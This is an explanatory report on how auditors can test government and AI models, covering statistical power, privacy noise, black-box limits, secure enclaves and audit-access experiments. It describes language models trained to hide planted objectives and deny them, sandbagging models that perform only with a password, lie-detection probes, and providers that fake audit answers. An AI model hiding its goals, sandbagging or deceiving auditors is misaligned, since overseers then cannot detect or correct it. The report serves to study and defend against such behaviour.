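Suppose the city flags a tenth of all claims, twice as many as its investigators can visit, and gives the auditor last year's flags for 1,000 native speakers and 1,000 other claimants. The standard error of the gap between the two flag rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

When both rates are near 10%, the standard error of the gap is 1.34 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 2.6 points. If the auditor finds flag rates of 11% and 9%, the 95% interval for the true gap runs from −0.6 to 4.6 points, so the auditor cannot tell from these records whether there is a gap.

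The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample, so halving it takes four times as many people. It is 1.3 points with 4,000 people per group and 5.3 points with 250. When the groups differ in size, the smaller one sets the limit. With 100 people in one group and 10,000 in the other, the margin is 5.9 points, and adding a million more to the larger group would barely change it. When the margin is 2.6 points, a true gap of that size would reach significance only about half the time. For the auditor to have an 80% chance of catching it, the gap would have to be about 3.8 points.

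To compare flag rates, the auditor needs only the flags. To compare how often the model wrongly flags honest people, the auditor must know who was honest, and the city learns that only about the claims it investigates. Error rates are also calculated from only part of each group, which makes the sample smaller. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of fairness audits for clinical risk models, found in a simulation that an audit needs roughly 8,000 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates between groups. None of the 78 subgroups in its benchmark was that large. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black patients without insurance, had 30.

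*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for testing to be useful. Where a system turns down 90% of all applicants, a test cannot show that a group of fewer than 35 fares worse, even if the system refuses every one of them. The paper uses the standard formula only when each group contains at least 30 people with each outcome, which means about 300 people at a 10% flag rate. For smaller groups it switches to a Bayesian method, which gives intervals that reflect the uncertainty but are very wide.

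Two more cautions apply to any verdict near the pass-fail threshold. An auditor who compares twenty groups at the 95% level should expect about one false alarm even if the model treats everyone alike. The verdict may also depend on how the arithmetic is done, including its numerical precision. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) repeated fairness audits of the same models under different arithmetic rules. Six of the 17 verdicts whose 95% interval contained the threshold changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The split was chosen after the results were known, and many verdicts shared the same records, but the pattern is what one would expect.

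When a group is too small to give a clear result, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling the result unresolved rather than fair, and collecting more data or merging groups. If the auditor still suspects harm, the paper advises using other evidence: the features the system uses, how the decision procedure works, and documented practice. An auditor who has only the system's flags has none of this evidence, so the case for outside-the-box access is stronger for smaller groups.

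### Noise and blanked cells

So far the auditor has had exact counts. A city that worries about privacy may release only protected counts, most often with random noise added or small numbers blanked out.

Differential privacy is the formal version of adding noise. It guarantees that the published figures would look nearly the same whether or not any one person's record was in the data, so nobody can learn much about that person from them. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means stronger protection. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ that factor is about 1.105, which is strong protection.

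For a count, the usual method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the scale of this noise as $1/\varepsilon$ for a simple count, because one person can change the count by at most 1. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ times the scale, so at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ it is about 14, and the noise exceeds 30 in either direction about one time in twenty.

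If the model flagged 4 claimants in a group of 40, the published number after the noise might easily be 18 or −10. The auditor could not tell whether the model flags nobody in the group or nearly half of it. In a group of 10,000 with 1,000 flags, the same noise hardly matters.

The noise can also be larger than the simple formula gives. *Applying Differential Privacy*, a Singapore government guide, sets the noise scale at the query's sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon$, where sensitivity is the most that one person's data can change the answer. If one person can file three claims a year and the city counts claims, the standard deviation triples to about 42. Repeated questions also require more noise, because each answer reveals a little about the people in the data. If a city splits a total $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 evenly across ten questions about the same people, it must answer each at 0.01,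 which gives a standard deviation of about 141 even when one person can change each count by at most one.

Small-cell suppression is cruder. The city blanks any count below a threshold, such as 10. For the group of 40, the auditor can conclude only that the model flagged between 0 and 9 people, a rate of 0 to 22.5%. If only one count is blank, anyone can work it out by subtraction (2,000 flags in total minus 1,996 in the other groups leaves 4), so the city must hide a second group's count too.

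The table compares the two methods for two groups of equal size, each with a 10% flag rate. It assumes that the auditor knows the group sizes exactly.

| People per group | 95% margin on the gap, exact counts | Same margin with noise at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Flag count if the city blanks numbers below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | about 13 points | about 100 points | Almost always hidden |
| 100 | 8.3 points | about 40 points | Hidden nearly half the time |
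| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 4.7 points | Shown |
| 4,000 | 1.3 points | 1.6 points | Shown |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | Shown |

The auditor knows the scale of the added noise and can widen the margin of error to match, but can't calculate anything from a suppressed count. However, suppression leaves the counts for large groups exact, and it still shows extreme results. If the model flagged 15 of the 40, for example, the number would appear. Both methods lose information mainly about small minorities, whose treatment is often the reason for the audit. The city can reduce this loss by combining several years of data before it adds noise or suppresses counts. Better still, it can let the auditor see exact counts in a secure room and apply these protections only to the results that leave it.

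### What queries cannot find

All the arithmetic above assumes that the auditor is testing the same model that scores real claims. But an audited body that controls the test interface can give an auditor different results from those the public gets, much as Volkswagen's cars emitted less in emissions tests than on the road. This can also happen by accident, since a city's test copy might be last year's version.

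*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) cites a recent case from outside government. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta monitored what Japanese regulators searched for in its public ad library when they investigated scam ads, and deleted the ads that those searches would find. As a result, the regulators saw fewer scam ads than users did.

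*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) proves that an auditor who relies on a single interface cannot detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold, however many queries they send. Detection becomes possible with a second source that the audited body does not control, even an imperfect one, provided that the auditor estimates its accuracy from independent information. In an experiment on census records, the method had a 70% chance of detecting manipulation with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) develops another approach, in which the auditor may use private knowledge of what the right answers should look like. Godinot and colleagues instead have the provider answer a much larger set of questions without knowing which ones count, so that it would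 have to falsify far more answers to hide the same gap.

The benefit model's auditor has a second source of evidence, because claimants know whether an investigator visited them. The auditor could ask roughly a hundred of them and compare their answers with the model's flags. The match would be imperfect, since investigators visit only half the flagged claims, but it can be enough. Nobody outside the agency knows which messages the message model ranked highly last night, so its auditor would need the agency's own logs or cryptographic proof that the audited model is the deployed one.

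Queries can miss some behaviour even when nobody tampers with the answers. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves safely except under a condition that is rare in testing and common in use. He gives the example of a self-driving car tested almost entirely in dry weather and sold to someone who lives where it often snows. If the condition appears in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of test cases (unrelated to the privacy parameter $\varepsilon$), an auditor needs about $3/\varepsilon$ queries for a 95% chance of meeting it even once, by the rule of three. If it appears in one test case in 100,000, that is 300,000 queries. Srivastava also proves that, in the worst case, choosing each query based on earlier answers does not solve the problem. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can even have hidden behaviour that no feasible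 number of queries would reveal.

Srivastava's paper is a preprint, and it assumes that the model looks exactly like a safe one everywhere else. White-box access helps, but even with a perfect probe of the model's internals, his guarantee requires about 39,500 samples to estimate the risk to within five points at 95% confidence. The benefit model is much easier to audit, because an auditor with white-box access can read its trees.

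### The case for black-box access

Although Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, accept that queries have blind spots, they argue that every auditor should get at least black-box access. Their main reason is that other kinds of evidence can mislead. The same training data or procedure can produce many different models, depending on choices made along the way, so auditors can learn what a system does only from the finished model.

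They also see practical merits in it:

- It exposes little of the vendor's technology or data.
- Auditors can try situations that have not happened yet, including before launch.
- One standard test can work on many systems, and still works after the vendor changes the model's design.
- An AI system will answer thousands of test cases cheaply, whereas an auditor of human recruiters would have to assemble the recruiters and hope that they behaved as usual.

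Query results show how a system behaves in practice only if the auditor reaches the real system, so Cen and Alur go too far when they write that the results "are guaranteed to be faithful". They list protection against manipulation as future work. They do acknowledge that queries cannot reveal what the developers intended, whether they followed good practice, or why the system harmed a particular person. One of their examples is Facebook's decision around 2017 to give emotional reactions five times the weight of likes when it ranked posts. An earlier look at the training procedure might have made the company justify that choice before it spread angry content.

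Perhaps their most useful idea for government is to treat an audit as a hypothesis test and ask who carries the burden of proof. The earlier result was a two-point gap with a margin of 2.6. If the rules tolerate a gap of up to three points, an auditor who presumes that the model complies would pass the city, because the data cannot show that the gap exceeds three. An auditor who presumes that it does not comply would fail the city, because the gap could be as large as 4.6. The second presumption would give the city a reason to release more records. With 10,000 people per group and the same two-point gap, the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8, and the city would pass under either presumption.

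Under the first presumption, the city does better by handing over as little as possible. Cen and Alur find this incentive in a New York City law on hiring software, which requires a "statistically significant" bias audit without saying what the auditor should presume. A statistical test can reject a presumption but cannot confirm it, so a fair tool could not satisfy that wording if the auditor presumed fairness. Measurement can partly settle how much access beyond queries is worth granting, and Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) have begun that work in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*.

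The proofs show that an audited body could deceive an auditor and that a model could hide dangerous behavior, but not how many do. Known cases are also a poor guide, because successful concealment leaves no record. A regulator could estimate the rate by taking a random sample of the bodies that pass a query test and inspecting their systems with full access. Even if sixty such inspections found no deception, the true rate could still be about one in twenty.

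## Experiments on how much access auditors need

Several research teams have built AI systems with a known fault, given auditors different amounts of access and recorded which auditors found it. More records helped most when auditors wanted to measure a gap between two groups, while seeing inside the model helped most when they suspected false answers. None of the experiments used a government system.

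### The 2024 argument

At the start of 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models consisted almost entirely of sending questions and reading answers. Casper and colleagues argued that year that this was not rigorous enough, in a paper that surveys existing research and reports no new experiments. Much of its evidence concerns attacks, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. An attacker who can see the gradients can calculate which change to an input will do the most damage, while one who can only query the model has to guess. The public could only query GPT-4 and Claude 2, and researchers first developed several of the most effective attacks on them using open models.

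The survey also cites work showing that fine-tuning, or further training, on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of the safety training in some language models. An auditor who can only send queries cannot test for this. Other researchers examined widely used training datasets and found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that earlier users had overlooked.

This evidence is good on what deep access makes possible, but weaker on how much an auditor loses without it, given the same target and time. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some black-box attacks on language models were competitive, and that people writing prompts by hand had found some of the best ones.

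### Three resources and three tasks

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure the loss. They varied three things that an auditor can have more or less of:

- access, meaning how far into the model the auditor can see;
- data, meaning how many queries the auditor can make (the model's training data is a separate matter, which they did not test);
- compute, which they measured as the size of the auditor's own analysis software.

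In place of a human auditor, the researchers used a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor could see and gives a verdict. They trained each probe on cases with known answers, then scored it on cases it had not seen. They did this 64 times for each combination of the three resources.

At the lowest level of access, the probe receives only the model's final answer. The next level adds the score or probabilities behind the answer. Further levels add the hidden layers, the intermediate stages of a neural network's calculation, starting with the one nearest the output and working back towards the input.

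| | Fairness gap | Swapped answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the probe must work out | The size of the gap between two groups' average results | Whether a reported answer belongs to the query or comes from another input | Whether a language model's reply is a lie |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama, Qwen) |
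| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 replies per model |
| Probe size | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

Each classifier took five numbers about an invented person, one of which marked the person's group. To produce a wide range of fairness gaps, the researchers rewarded some classifiers during training for treating the groups differently and penalised others for it. They trained the probes on 1,155 of the classifiers and tested them on 253 new ones.

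More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, at least for the larger probes, and a larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points. Deeper access cut it by only 1 to 3 points, probably because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, which an auditor can estimate from the answers alone.

**Swapped answers.** The developer cheats by finding, for each query, a very similar input that gets the opposite answer with about the same confidence. It runs the model on that input and reports the result as the answer to the original query. A city could do this with the benefit model by reporting the result for a near-identical claimant whom the model does not flag.

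The researchers scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Access to the raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the first one 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that the model actually processed. The total, about 0.69, is far from reliable, though the average includes probes trained on a single query per model. More data hardly helped beyond about 100 queries.

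The result also depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In one variant, the developer picked the nearest input with the opposite answer without matching the confidence, and the raw score alone was enough to detect the cheating almost perfectly. Nobody tested a developer who also invents the hidden-layer values, which Goyal and colleagues expect to be harder.

**Lies.** The replies came from a public dataset in which a user asks a language model whether a statement is true, for example that Bishkek is a city. A separate instruction, which the probe does not see, tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer to a question it otherwise gets right. The hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

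### An exchange rate

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves, each joining the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. Where a curve slopes, an auditor can make up for less of one resource with more of another.

Their published curves show the best of the 64 runs, so they overstate the auditor's typical performance. The table below instead gives their averages for lie detection across all four language models, with the largest probe.

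| What the probe sees | 100 replies | 300 | 560 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| The same plus one hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| The same plus six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the table, an auditor scores 0.81 with either 560 text-only replies or 300 replies that include word probabilities. So a developer who wants to keep the word probabilities secret could instead give the auditor nearly twice as many replies. Within the range tested, extra replies do not make up for withholding the hidden layer. An auditor with 3,000 replies and no hidden layer scores 0.90, below the 0.92 that 100 replies and one hidden layer would give.

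That is an average, and the models differ. Llama and Qwen follow the pattern, but on Gemma the two auditors tie at 0.93, and on Mistral the auditor with 3,000 replies and no hidden layer scores higher, 0.88 to 0.85. An auditor would not know in advance whether a given model follows the pattern.

Probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on. With the most data and the deepest access, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing in a setting where a user with a stated harmful purpose asks a multiple-choice question and the model picks a different answer from its usual one. Extra training data made probes with hidden-layer access slightly worse on new lies, presumably because they had learned features specific to the first kind. The table above covers only that first kind, so an access standard that a regulator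 based on it may not work for others.

### Hunting for planted behaviour

Goyal and colleagues' probes had a known target, whereas in an auditing game one team plants something in a model and other teams must work out what it is. In the best-known game, run in 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model on 52 false beliefs about reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The model learned to exploit these beliefs, and further training taught it to hide them.

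*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams in an auditing game found the model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, the team that could only query the model failed. This is probably the most quoted evidence for deep access, but it comes from four teams and one model. The successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so we cannot tell which of the two made the difference.

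Researchers have since tested new methods on an open copy of the model, built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reports that standard techniques never detect the copy's hidden behaviour. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that compares the copy's word scores with those of the original model. Words such as "chocolate" stood out, and the method found words related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The researchers could match those words against a known list, which a real auditor would not have.

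People cannot replay an auditing game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to the behaviour. The agent could chat with the model and use one extra tool. It then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right. They ran the agent 16 times on each pairing of model and tool.

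The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool, a black-box method in which a second AI model wrote many varied openings of text for the target to continue. White-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier models. On models with the toughest training against confession, they lowered success by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with chat alone. One white-box tool, which pushed the model's internal signals towards honesty, cut overall success to 22.3%. The altered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent followed the false leads.

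This result is only limited evidence against white-box access, because the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that raw readings of a model's internals were too long and noisy for it to use directly. The tools that did best also needed more than a chat window. They let the auditor feed in raw text, write the first words of the model's reply, or make the model write the user's side of the conversation. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No white-box tool helped to find it. When the agent had the model write many user messages, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs. Before agreeing to "black-box access", an auditor should therefore find out which of these three functions the interface allows.

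*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a similar ranking. Auditors who had readings from inside the model did better than those who saw only its inputs and outputs, but other methods did better still. Readings taken from the model before the secret was added did not help, and some misled the auditor.

Auditors with extensive access can also wrongly conclude that a model is sandbagging, which means hiding its ability during a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by the UK AI Security Institute with the research groups FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three did not sandbag but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

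A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to find the two sandbagging models among the five. They could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal signals. They classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging all three honest models. With 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, still below the 2.5 expected from random guessing.

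Training was nevertheless the most useful permission. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored both sandbaggers to full performance. Training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in performance did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues say that one team and ten models, including those in a trial round, are too few to estimate detection rates.

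### What carries over to government systems

The finding on fairness gaps should carry over, because the gap is calculated from the model's answers, whether the model has five inputs or Rotterdam's 315. The specific numbers will not carry over, because Goyal and colleagues' probes learned from more than a thousand similar models whose gaps were known, and no auditor has a thousand benefit models to train probes on. An auditor would instead subtract one group's flag rate from the other's, and would need far more than 100 claims for a useful margin of error.

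The other findings transfer less well, for several reasons:

- The researchers planted the faults on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training of this kind may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. The skewed fraud labels in the benefit model are a fault of the second kind, and none of these experiments looked for anything like them.
- The hosts cooperated fully. Goyal and colleagues contrast this with the outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Three researchers had six days in OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact their report.
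- Compute meant the size of the probe. An agency with a classified language model faces a different cost, since someone has to provide a secure machine big enough to run the model for the auditor. (The computing itself is cheap. Reading the hidden layers for the main lie-detection data took 2.4 hours of graphics-processor time across all four models.)
- Nobody varied the auditor's access to documents, logs or staff. An auditor of a government system may well get more from those than from another layer of a neural network.

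### What the benefit model's auditor should ask for first

The benefit model's decision trees have no hidden layers to open, and the experiments suggest starting somewhere else entirely, with the records.

The auditor should first request all 20,000 of last year's claims, with the flag and score each received at the time, the claimant's language and other group details, and the result of any investigation. The flags and group details are enough to measure the gap in flag rates, with a sample hundreds of times larger than the one in Goyal and colleagues' probes. The scores also protect against swapped answers, because the auditor can put some of the same claims through the city's test interface and check whether the scores match. To cheat, the city would have to falsify the old records too. This request exposes a lot of personal data, so the auditor should probably work on it in a secure room,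 but it reveals little of the consulting firm's design.

Next, the auditor should ask to run invented claims and see the score for each one. Seeing only whether each claim was flagged is much less useful. In the experiment on swapped answers, probes that returned only a yes or no revealed nothing. The city can easily grant this access unless the vendor's software hides the score.

The third request is for the training records, including how past investigators chose their cases. The experiments support this request only weakly, since the training data was just one of the things the successful side had in the 2025 game. The better argument is that an auditor needs those records to spot the skew in the fraud labels.

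The auditor doesn't need the trees until the scores fail to match or a result needs explaining. If the city offered the trees immediately in place of the claims, the auditor should refuse, because the size of the gap depends on who applies for benefits, which the trees don't record.

The order is different for the message model, because it is a language model that the agency trained further after buying it. The auditor should ask early for an interface that accepts raw text, access to at least one hidden layer, and the supplier's original model. The auditor could then compare the original with the agency's version to look for what the further training changed, as in *Diff Mining*. This may require the consent of the supplier, which has no obvious reason to agree.

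## Trials of secure enclaves and cryptographic audits

The supplier of the message model's underlying language model might agree to an audit more readily if the auditor could not copy the model. A secure enclave can prevent this because even the computer's operator cannot read what is inside it. The supplier loads its model, the auditor loads the test questions, and only an agreed result comes out. OpenMined, a non-profit that writes open-source software for this purpose, tried the idea with public stand-ins in 2024 and helped run it on a commercial model in 2026. Nobody seems to have tried it on a government system.

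### How an enclave audit runs

Suppose the consulting firm refuses to hand over the benefit model's trees, and the auditor refuses to show the firm 3,000 test claims because the firm might tune the model to them. The steps below follow the 2024 pilot described in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, with the benefit model in place of the pilot's model.

1. Each side publishes a mock version of its secret. The firm's mock accepts a claim and returns a meaningless score, and the auditor's mock is a handful of made-up claims in the right format.
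2. The auditor writes the test code against the mocks. In this case the code runs each claim twice, changing only the claimant's language, and counts the flags that change.
3. Both sides read the code and the rules attached to it, which state what may go in, what may come out and who receives it. If they are satisfied, they sign.
4. The enclave produces a signed certificate of the exact software it is running, and each side checks it. This is attestation.
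5. Each side sends its real secret through an encrypted channel that ends inside the enclave.
6. The enclave runs the code that both sides signed.
7. It releases the approved result ("11 of 3,000 flags changed") to the people whom the rules name.
8. It shuts down and deletes everything else.

Whoever rents the machine can switch it off at any time but has no other privileges. The general problem is called secure multi-party computation. In the textbook example, two millionaires want to learn which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances.

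### What stands behind the certificate

Without an enclave, the company that runs a computer can read everything on it. It can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back invented results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how an enclave guards against both. The chip maker burns secret numbers into each chip during manufacture. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key to encrypt the enclave's memory, and it destroys the key when the enclave shuts down.

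The signature covers a hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one character of the software changes. Each layer of software hashes the next one before handing over control, so the certificate covers everything from the start-up code to the test program. The auditor includes a fresh random number in the request, which prevents the host from replaying an old certificate.

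A fingerprint is useful only if the auditor knows which program it belongs to. The best solution is a reproducible build, which lets anyone compile the public source code, get an identical file and compare the hashes. Without one, the auditor knows only that the enclave is running some fixed program. The lowest layers, inside the chip, are closed, so everyone has to trust the chip maker for those. Trask and colleagues point out that these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard to use them against one particular auditor.

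Under this design, the host and the chip maker would have to collude to cheat. But the certificate proves only which code ran, so the enclave will reveal the test claims if both sides carelessly sign code that prints them.

A model owner may also want to keep outsiders from reading the program that runs its model, and an auditor may want to hide how it scores the answers. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code, while software checks that the hidden parts call only functions on an agreed list. The list contains basic operations from open libraries, such as adding two tables of numbers, and nothing that can send data out. The hidden code therefore cannot leak the other side's secret, whatever it calculates.

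### The 2024 pilot

OpenMined ran its first test with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). GPT-2, a small, publicly available language model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, stood in for the institute's confidential questions. Each organisation kept its stand-in on its own servers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, using an NVIDIA H100 graphics chip (GPU) and an AMD processor.

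Creating, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds, or about 4% of that time, and the participants spent the rest agreeing on what to run.

Later negotiations between these organisations will be harder, because this one covered only five rows of public data and a model with no secrets to protect. The pilot was also a single run. Trask and colleagues had planned to judge it partly by how long each organisation took to obtain internal approvals, which would probably take longer than the negotiation in practice, but they published no figure. Even at the pilot's pace, twenty follow-up questions from an auditor, each needing its own code and signatures, would occupy all the parties for about nine hours.

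The people on the call also found the technical detail hard to follow and asked for something like the padlock icon web browsers show for a secure connection. The reviewers could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which would not be acceptable for a commercial model.

### The 2026 test of a Google model

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 27 August 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had put its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model through a double-blind evaluation. Until then, Google had relied on contracts and on promises not to log outside testers' prompts.

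In the first of two runs, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve that no model had ever processed. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the replies and had its own staff judge them. In the second run, the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

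The joint technical report by Trask and colleagues does not give the model's scores, the number of prompts or the running times. It shows that two organisations with something to lose agreed to put their secrets in the same secure environment. That is real progress on 2024, but it provides little evidence of how well the method finds faults. Despite the elaborate setup, AVERI still had only black-box access.

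The report is frank about three gaps:

- Some of Google's code remained closed to inspection. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from open libraries would have taken too much engineering, so the list of permitted functions could not cover everything. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders cannot reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because each build takes private signing keys as an input. The source code is open, and outsiders have validated the build process.
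- Google's own services signed and verified the enclave's certificate.

Google therefore owned the model, ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave. The design relies on the host and the chip maker not colluding against the customer, but here AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the host itself. Microsoft hosted the 2024 test but was not a party to it, and the certificate came through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA.

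| | 2024 pilot | 2026 evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a public stand-in | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, proprietary |
| Test material | Five rows of public biology data | Unpublished prompts from MLCommons and the Singapore institute |
| Cloud host | Microsoft | Google |
| Who checked the enclave's certificate | Microsoft and NVIDIA services | Google services |
| Main weakness | No real secrets; architecture visible | Some code closed to inspection; host also owned the model |
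| Published measurements | 28 min 3 s in total, of which 71 s was transfer and computation | None |

The arrangement protects better against carelessness than against a determined owner. Carelessness is still a serious problem. Trask and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found strong evidence that benchmark questions had leaked into the training of roughly half of the 31 models it tested. Nobody at Google could have copied AVERI's prompts into a training set by mistake. To steal them on purpose, Google would probably have had to subvert a security product that it sells to its customers, a large risk for a better score on one benchmark.

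Model size is another limit. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite ran on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues describe this as the next milestone. The 2024 team warned that the timing of messages between GPUs could itself reveal something about a model's design.

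### Tying the test to the model in use

The joint report describes no check that the weights in the enclave were the same ones that answer the public. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues designed a protocol to provide such a check in *Attestable Audits* (2025). Each of its three stages runs in an enclave.

1. **Preparation** is optional. If the model is too large for the audit, an enclave compresses it and certifies that the small version came from the large one.
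2. **Audit.** The enclave loads the model, the test code and the test data, runs the test and releases one overall result. It then publishes a certificate in a public log, tying that result to the hashes of the model and the test.
3. **Use.** The live model runs in an enclave as well. Before it answers anyone, the enclave calculates the model's hash and stops unless

$$\mathrm{HASH}(M_{\text{live}}) = \mathrm{HASH}(M_{\text{audited}})$$

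Each reply comes with a certificate that covers the model, the question, the answer and the audit result. A user who gets a bad answer can take the certificate to a regulator. Under this protocol, a letter telling a claimant to expect an investigator could include proof that the audited benefit model had scored the claim. The hash would have to cover both the model's trees and the threshold for flagging a claim. The protocol would also detect an accidental audit of last year's version.

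Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype for testing and certification on Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. They used Llama 3.1, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per parameter. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversation, and compared the enclave with three ordinary machines.

| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores (same hourly price as the enclave) | No enclave, GPU |
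|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge score | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic replies | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10% compared with the same four cores outside it. Running the model in the enclave cost 2.2 times as much, mainly because it needed a larger machine, part of which has to stay outside the enclave. The lack of a GPU slowed the model far more. At these speeds, the enclave would take about 15 hours to process 100,000 tokens, and the GPU about 8 minutes.

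In Schnabl and colleagues' table, running the model in an enclave costs about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Their headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without an enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). They expect a version with GPU enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps 5 times. For both OpenMined pilots, the reported slowdown from a GPU enclave is below 5%, but neither pilot measured it. The 2026 report takes the figure from NVIDIA, which sells the chips.

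The compressed model answered 51.4% of the general knowledge questions correctly in the enclave, while the uncompressed model answered 58.9% correctly on the GPU. Two runs of the compressed model outside the enclave scored about the same as the one inside, so the enclave did not cause the gap. Schnabl and colleagues attribute it to compression and to how much text the model could take in at once. The preparation certificate proves that the small model came from the large one, but not that they behave alike, and the general knowledge scores suggest that they do not quite. Toxicity rates were nearly identical, at 12 and 13 replies in 500.

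The benefit model is small enough to audit without these problems. If it has 300 trees with ten questions each, scoring a claim takes 3,000 simple comparisons. The cheapest enclave could score the city's 20,000 claims in seconds, with no compression.

### Proofs that need no special chip

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For an audit, the consulting firm would first publish a commitment to its model, which, like a hash, reveals nothing about the trees but stops the firm from swapping them later. The firm would then run the model on an agreed set of claims and hand over the flags with a proof that the committed model produced them. The auditor could check the proof on an ordinary computer without having to trust any chip maker. A proof can also cover a statistic, for instance by showing that the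 flag rates of two groups differ by less than three percentage points.

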